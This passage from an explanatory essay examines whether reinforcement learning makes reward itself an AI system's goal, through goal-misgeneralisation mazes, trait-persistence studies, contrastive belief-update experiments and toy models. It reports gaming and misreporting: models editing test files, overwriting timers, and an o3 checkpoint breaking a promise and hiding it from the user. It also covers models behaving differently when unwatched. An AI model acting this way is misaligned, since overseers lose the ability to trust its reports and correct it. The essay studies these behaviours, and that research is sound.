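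Turner returned to the claim in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), after language models had become notorious for cheating on programming tasks. For example, a model asked to write a function might just write in the answers that the tests expect. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model satisfies the test in an unintended way, and distinguishes it from trying to increase the reward for its own sake. Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* gradually encouraged an earlier Claude model towards changing its own reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

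Turner withdrew one argument from the 2022 essay. Turner had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so other goals would form before a routine for seeking reward could. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner therefore came to think reward optimisation more likely, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

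Some readers thought the distinction mattered less than Turner supposed. One wrote that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to "want" to solve the task, even by tampering with the code that tests their work, which is closer to pursuing reward than to doing what the user intended. Another cited an AI that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. It is unclear whether the timer is part of the reward function or just something the reward function measures.

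Readers also noticed that a system in ordinary use generally has no reward number to increase, because nobody is training it. Releasing a system that wanted only that number would therefore test how it behaves once the reward is removed. One reader expected such a system to become confused and behave incoherently. If released systems behave much as they did in training, that is some evidence against a desire for the number itself, but not against a desire to do whatever would have earned a high score.

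### The coin and the coloured shapes

A removal test on a frozen system can help show what its goal is, but not whether that goal would survive more training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who measured reward-seeking in language models, cite a well-known earlier example. In a video game, an agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Nobody could have seen this during training, because both policies earned the same reward, but an experimenter can find out by moving the coin.

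Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something its developers did not intend. Like Allport's musician, such an agent continues to pursue what used to accompany the reward.

Brown and Young tried to predict such goals from a system's training history. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in mazes that changed every time. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. Some agents had one goal throughout, such as reaching a red cross. Others had a second stage of training with a different goal, and each stage lasted three million moves. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. The agent had never seen most of these pairs together.

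The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not taught them how to choose between two objects. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often, leaving out near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

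An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds after the second stage. Across the experiment, agents kept valuing colours and shapes that had featured only in their first goal, although reaching an object with those features had earned no reward during the second stage.

Brown and Young's explanation is that an object's value to an agent is roughly the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and that training raises those values until the agent pursues the current goal reliably enough. Suppose that every feature starts at 0, that all features are equally easy to learn, and that training stops when the goal is worth 2. The features then end up with these values:

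| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, training on the red cross leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged, so the agent values its old goal as much as its new one. In the third row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so it learns less about crosses. Its old goal, the red diamond, is worth 2.5 and its new goal 2, so it would choose the old goal about 62% of the time. Real agents learned some features faster than others, so their values differ from those in the table, but they also valued crosses much less if they had first learned to seek a red diamond. Rats likewise learn little about a new cue when an old one already predicts the food.

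The full version of this model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared across all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last goal. A version that used both goals but ignored their order was correct in 87%, so the order in which an agent had learned its goals mattered much less than which goals it had learned.

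These agents did more than repeat a movement, because they found their way to the old goal in mazes they had never seen. The rats that always turned left in the plus-maze could not do this. But most of the agents never saw the old goal in the second stage of training, so they had no chance to learn that it was no longer rewarded, like the pianist who stays away from the piano for a year and unlearns nothing. In Brown and Young's model, an agent does start to unlearn a goal if the old object is present during later training and visiting it means missing the new one, so it is too early to say that these goals would resist extinction. Larger systems might also behave differently, since the agents all had the same kind of network and Brown and Young trained each one only once.

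### Whether trained traits survive further training

Developers of language models have an obvious interest in whether good behaviour survives later training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained a model at OpenAI to be truthful, fair, cautious about risk and open to correction. They put the model in realistic situations, such as a user who wants to publish a medical claim that may be false, and rewarded it for responding well. These conversations made up only 5% of its reinforcement learning. They then trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. These are the changes in score, on scales where 1 is best:

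| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with trained traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models got much worse at giving medical advice, which was the aim of the harmful training, but the model with trained traits lost far less of its good behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, later training in the mazes mostly didn't change the values of features that were not in the new goal. But here the effects of the harmful training did spread widely in the other model, so something about the earlier training had limited the damage.

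The traits may not be why the model was harder to corrupt by training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change. They had a better comparison when they tested whether instructions to act like a bad medical adviser would corrupt the model, because the other model in that test had received the same amount of reinforcement learning without the traits. Its average score fell by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the model with trained traits, while instructions to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. So the traits probably made the model harder to corrupt by instruction, but this test does not show that they made it harder to corrupt by training.

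Bad behaviour can persist too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes that language models learned to exploit for reward. In several cases, the same exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had learned them by imitating examples. This supports the suspicion that reinforcement learning can entrench whatever behaviour it teaches, good or bad.

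Once a system choosing between left and right goes left 99% of the time, rewarding it for going right changes its policy slowly because it so rarely goes right. Developers don't have to wait for it to go right if they train it to imitate examples of going right. The update to the score for right is then proportional to 0.99 instead of 0.0099, or 100 times as large. A trait could therefore look persistent if the later training used rewards and fragile if it used examples. To compare the persistence of two traits, researchers should use the same kind of later training on both and start from models that show the traits equally often.

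Traits can also survive because the later reward doesn't depend on them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can do a coding task in two ways that earn the same reward, for example intending to help the user or intending to get a high score. Whichever way is more common at the start gets larger updates, which make it more common still. Suppose the model begins by helping in 6% of its attempts, aiming at the score in 4%, and failing in the other 90%. By the time it fails only 1% of the time, the helpful approach accounts for about 92% of its attempts and the score-seeking one for between 7% and 8%. If the two starting percentages were swapped, the score-seeking approach would account for about 92% instead.

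An observer could not tell these two histories apart from performance alone, since both models improve at the same rate. The difference might show when helping the user and getting a high score require different actions. The reward would have trained the model to do the task without determining its reason for doing it, just as the young pianist could have kept practising either for praise or from a liking for music.

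These calculations describe a very simple learner. Geodesic reports that Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) produced a similar pattern in language models they had built to have mixed motives, but considers it an open question whether traits that arise naturally would survive reinforcement learning in the same way. To test this, it proposes giving a model a harmless quirk that does not affect the reward, such as calling code bugs "goblins", and checking whether the quirk remains after training.

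### Desire in a system that has stopped learning

Developers usually stop updating a version of a model when they release it. Whether the model then has intrinsic desires depends partly on what a desire is. According to Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. The algorithm that trained the coin-collecting agent treated the coin as a reward. If the algorithm counts as part of the agent, the theory implies that the agent desired the coin, even though it had only learned to run to the right, and that it lost this desire when its developers switched off the learning.

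That is an odd result, because switching off the learning doesn't change how the agent plays. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Juan, the dancer, still desires his partner's smile when he is asleep and learning nothing, and that a frozen system might keep its desires too if its learning could resume. This reply works for a system that developers have paused for the night, but it is less convincing for a copy that nobody will ever train again, unless the possibility of training it is enough. Arpaly and Schroeder could also say that the algorithm is only the developers' tool, in which case the agent never had the desire.

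Some systems still learn, in a sense, after their parameters are frozen. The network that switches sides after a few failures uses the rewards it sees to change what it does next, so on the reward theory it could still desire those rewards. On Pober's revised theory, a desire is a prediction of reward. A frozen value learner would therefore keep its desire for whatever it last estimated to be rewarding, because its estimates could no longer change. A policy that simply goes left, with no estimate of the reward for doing so, would have no desire on this theory, even during training.

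De Font Reaulx notes that reward's two roles, as a teaching signal and as a target, have conflicting requirements. A teaching signal should be simple enough to be innate, while a target should be what gives things their basic value to an agent. A frozen system has no more signals to learn from, so the reward theory has little to apply to, but one can still ask what the system is trying to achieve.

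On the action-based theory, freezing a system makes no difference to whether it has desires. The coin-collecting agent desires to reach the right-hand end of the level if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will get it there, but it is unclear whether it has beliefs. A system that always goes left doesn't need beliefs to do so, and its behaviour is closer to a habit. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes are better candidates for having beliefs because they find new routes, but nobody tested whether they would respond to information that a route had become useless. A language model that can read such information, change its plan and use a different tool is a better candidate still. If it pursues an outcome in this way, and not because it believes the outcome will lead to something else it wants, its desire for that outcome is intrinsic.

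Suppose an injury left a woman unable to learn from rewards, but she still got up every morning to feed her children and found another shop when the usual one was closed. On the reward theory, she might no longer have any intrinsic desire for them to be fed. Most people would surely say that she still wanted to feed them, and would cite her finding another shop as evidence. If a frozen machine has beliefs and adapts its actions to them in the same way, its inability to learn is not a good reason to deny that it has desires.

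## When training makes reward itself the goal

A released language model that finds new ways to finish a task evidently wants something, under the action-based definition of desire. It may want the task done, or it may want the reward it used to get for finishing such tasks. If training rewarded the right behaviour, the model's behaviour during training cannot show which it wants.

Suppose developers train a model to repair faulty programs, and a software grader gives it a point for each program that works. A model whose goal is to earn points will repair programs just as a model whose goal is to produce working programs will, so no one could tell the two apart even from a complete record of their training.

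Developers could correct the coin-collecting agent by moving the coin during training, because an agent that only ran to the right would then lose reward. This remedy fails on a model whose goal is reward, because in any new situation they add, the model will do what they intend as long as the grader is right and the model can tell what the grader rewards. Where the grader is wrong, as when it rewards hiding litter under a rug, training strengthens the unwanted goal.

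### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden aims. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They use "grader" for anything that judges the model, including a monitor that watches it after release.

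An obvious test for reward-seeking is to describe a grader in the prompt and see whether the model obeys it. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model gave an even number. Other models thought such text was a trap. One of them sided with the user because it expected the real graders to reward that, so it was still seeking reward even though it appeared loyal to the user.

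Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension", and the choice is usually a matter of taste. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each set had about 4,600 documents for each party. None showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no example to imitate.

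Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader, negative if it follows the leadership, and about zero if it ignores both.

The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because models treat one party's preference as evidence of another's. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

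To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two disagreed. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the method still gave the expected answer less reliably on the more complicated tasks.

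### The broken promise

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run meant to make o3 more capable, which included no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both ways of assigning the preferences. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents.

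Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In the test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool. These are the proportions of attempts in which it broke the promise, from about 300 attempts in each case:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
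|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the task. It made the promise, used the tool and did not mention this to the user. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model would face bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report.

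The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it trained on any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. It became honest when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest, probably because they made honesty more salient. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on who it believed was rewarding honesty.

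The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit their graders. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The first, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a gap on comprehensions of 86 percentage points, averaged over the three parties set against the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. For the second, a version of the open model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that the first model learned to exploit the grader faster and reasoned about reward more openly. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so learning one way to cheat had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

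### How much the experiment establishes

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models. The growth was strong on the short Python tasks and the promise test, but smaller and partly uncertain on two other sets of tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 behaves.

More runs would not remove the method's weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times before the models reliably used what they had learned, and some models still failed to recall it during complicated tasks. Small differences in how believable the documents were could favour one party and distort the size of a gap, but they would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. The researchers also did not check broadly whether the extra training had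 changed the models in other ways.

A model can also care about the grader's opinion without caring about reward. A new employee who hears that the firm's reviewers reject loops may avoid writing them because she thinks the reviewers know good code. The coding-style experiment doesn't rule out a similar motive in the model. The promise test is better evidence, because the model in the transcript recalled that the leadership objected to broken promises and broke one anyway.

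vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its training by reward. The effect did not appear. Perhaps that training did not make Olmo seek reward. Or perhaps the documents did not change its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour, which is the ambiguity that Højmark and colleagues had warned would attend any negative result on a new model. Either way, the o3 result does not yet support a general claim about training by reward.

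Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represented being graded even when its written reasoning did not mention it. Suppressing those representations lowered the model's reward in training, so they were affecting what it did. But suppressing them mostly changed style and presentation, and did not make the model behave badly.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would not show whether a model desires reward intrinsically. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. While a grader is present, both kinds of model do what they think it rewards.

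### Why one motive can spread through many tasks

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motives training will produce. It treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which they define as any "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would have acted differently without it. Patterns that go with high reward gain influence during training. The model therefore applies to both motives and skills Turner's idea that reward strengthens whatever routines were at work.

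Suppose a system trains on 100 kinds of programming task. Remembering to check the links helps with only one of them, building web pages, while working out what the grader will check could help with all 100. If both patterns help equally often where they apply, training strengthens the second 100 times as often as the first. A motive could spread this way even if the system hardly ever acted on it at first.

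*Physics of RL* turns this argument into a toy model. Some of the system's attempts at a task involve reasoning about reward and others do not. If p is the proportion that do, s is their success rate, and l is the success rate of the rest, then:

expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l

The essay calls l the local skill because it consists of tricks that work in one environment and may be useless in the next. Training changes p, s and l together, and each skill improves faster when more attempts use it.

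A simplified case shows what variety does. Suppose that there are N equally difficult environments, that reasoning about reward always succeeds (s = 1), and that a tendency to reason in this way carries over completely from one environment to another, while local skill does not carry over at all. The log-odds of p and l then change as follows:

change for p ∝ N·p(1 − p)(1 − l)

change for l ∝ (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

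The first formula is the rule for the system that chooses between left and right, with reward-seeking in place of left. The factor N is there because every environment contributes to the shared tendency. Suppose that p starts at 1% and l at 10%, and that training stops when the system succeeds in 99% of its attempts. These are the results:

| Number of environments | Attempts that involve reward-seeking | Success rate of the other attempts |
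|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 99% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 6 | 12% | 99% |
| 7 | 62% | 97% |
| 8 | 91% | 89% |
| 10 | 98% | 57% |
| 20 | 99% | 19% |

Reward-seeking spreads only while it does better than local skill. With up to six environments, local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes common. With eight or more, reward-seeking takes over first, and local skill then almost stops improving because so few attempts rely on it. All seven systems succeed 99% of the time, so their scores would not show which method each one relies on. But the system with 20 environments would fail at most of its tasks if it stopped reasoning about reward.

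The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more training environments it takes to make it common. For it to end up in more than half of attempts, training takes 7 environments if it starts at 1%, 67 if it starts at 0.1%, and 665 if it starts at 0.01%. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of pattern, and simulations with environments that differ from one another give similar results. The simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as direct skill.

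The argument depends mostly on these assumptions. If reasoning about reward were no more successful than local skill, it would have no advantage that could make it spread. One reader of the essay objected that the model ignores the effort of working out what a grader wants. If the system also needs local skill to produce what the grader wants, training might do better to improve that skill alone. The reader also observed that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a form of reward-seeking.

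A wish to do what the user intends would also help in many environments, and a variety of tasks gives reward-seeking no advantage over a motive that carries over equally well. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from the grader's mistakes. If the grader is wrong in 2% of tasks, and the reward-seeker earns full reward there while the helpful system earns none, their average rewards differ by 0.02. Reward-seeking would then displace helpfulness at one-fiftieth of the speed at which it would displace a motive that always failed. If the grader made no mistakes, reward-seeking would not gain at all. For developers worried about reward-seeking, correcting graders may therefore matter as much as the range of tasks.

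### Measuring the pressures of training

The toy model's author suggested testing it on language models in which researchers could measure, or even set, how much reward-seeking helps and how well it carries over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, later presented a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait need not be a motive, and the framework does not assume that reward-seeking will prevail. The researchers, who included some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training set-ups and models.

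Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. In the toy model, variety helps a general motive mainly because a fixed total leaves less training for each competing local skill. If developers spend 1,000 updates on one environment, a local skill and a general motive can each benefit from all of them. If they divide the updates evenly among 100 environments, each local skill can benefit from only 10, but a motive that carries over completely can still benefit from all 1,000.

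The o3 checkpoints are consistent with this account but don't test it. Reward-seeking grew during training, but no comparison run used the same amount of compute on fewer kinds of task. Redwood's models suggest another cause, since both had trained on tasks where cheating earned reward. A good test would vary the range of tasks and the grader's error rate separately.

### Other motives that fit the training

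Some researchers use the term fitness-seeking for a family of motives that includes reward-seeking. A fitness-seeking system aims at something closely tied to whatever decides which patterns survive. Its aim could be reward, a grader's good opinion, or being the version that the developers release. These aims favor the same behavior for most of training. They would conflict if, for example, the developers planned to discard any version with a suspiciously high score. A system that wanted reward would still go for the high score, while one that wanted to be released would hold back.

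A system can also do well in training with an aim that has nothing to do with selection. One reader of *Physics of RL* imagines an AI that developers train to promote dumbbells, but that learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It never has to think about reward, because pursuing its mistaken aim earns plenty of it. Or a system might have no general aim, only many local habits that together earn a high score.

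All of these systems could be equally well behaved while a reliable grader scores them. They should differ once they believe that no grader is present:

| What the system pursues | What it should do when it believes nobody is grading it |
|---|---|
| What the user intends | Carry on as before |
| A mistaken version of the task | Carry on with the mistaken version |
| Reward for its own sake | Drop the task, unless it finds something else to count as reward |
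| Reward as a means to another aim | Turn to the other aim |
| Being the version that developers release | Behave well only if it thinks its behaviour could still affect their choice |
| Nothing general, only local habits | Repeat them where the situation resembles training, and do poorly elsewhere |

The third prediction is the least definite. As Højmark and colleagues put it, the approval that the system was tracking is then undefined. The system might behave incoherently, look for another score to raise, or try to do what a good grader would reward if there were one, in which case it could behave perfectly well. *Physics of RL* accepts this last possibility, so calling a system a reward-seeker does not settle whether it will do harm.

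A reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake, and its desire to do the task well is instrumental, like the desire to practise in a pianist who wants only pleasure. If training produced the desire for reward and the developers then stopped the training, the system might go on wanting reward that nobody will ever give it. Its goal would outlast what produced it as clearly as the miser's does, but the goal would be reward itself.

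If training has made reward itself the goal, a removal test has to remove the system's belief that it is being scored as well as the reward. Switching off the reward makes no difference to a system that still believes someone is scoring it. A released model may well believe this, since companies do monitor their models, so its good behaviour after release is weak evidence that it cares about the task. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's representations of being graded were less active in ordinary use than in the training environments where they mattered most, but this doesn't mean they were absent.

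Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to remove the belief. They could train one copy of a model on documents in which nobody scores or reads a certain kind of conversation, and another on documents in which graders check every line of it. They would give both copies the same tasks. A large difference in behavior would suggest that the model had been behaving well for a grader. If there were no difference, the model might care about the task, or it might be acting from habit. To tell these apart, the researchers could block the usual way of doing the task, as with the school's broken pump, and see whether the copy that believed it was unwatched looked for another way.
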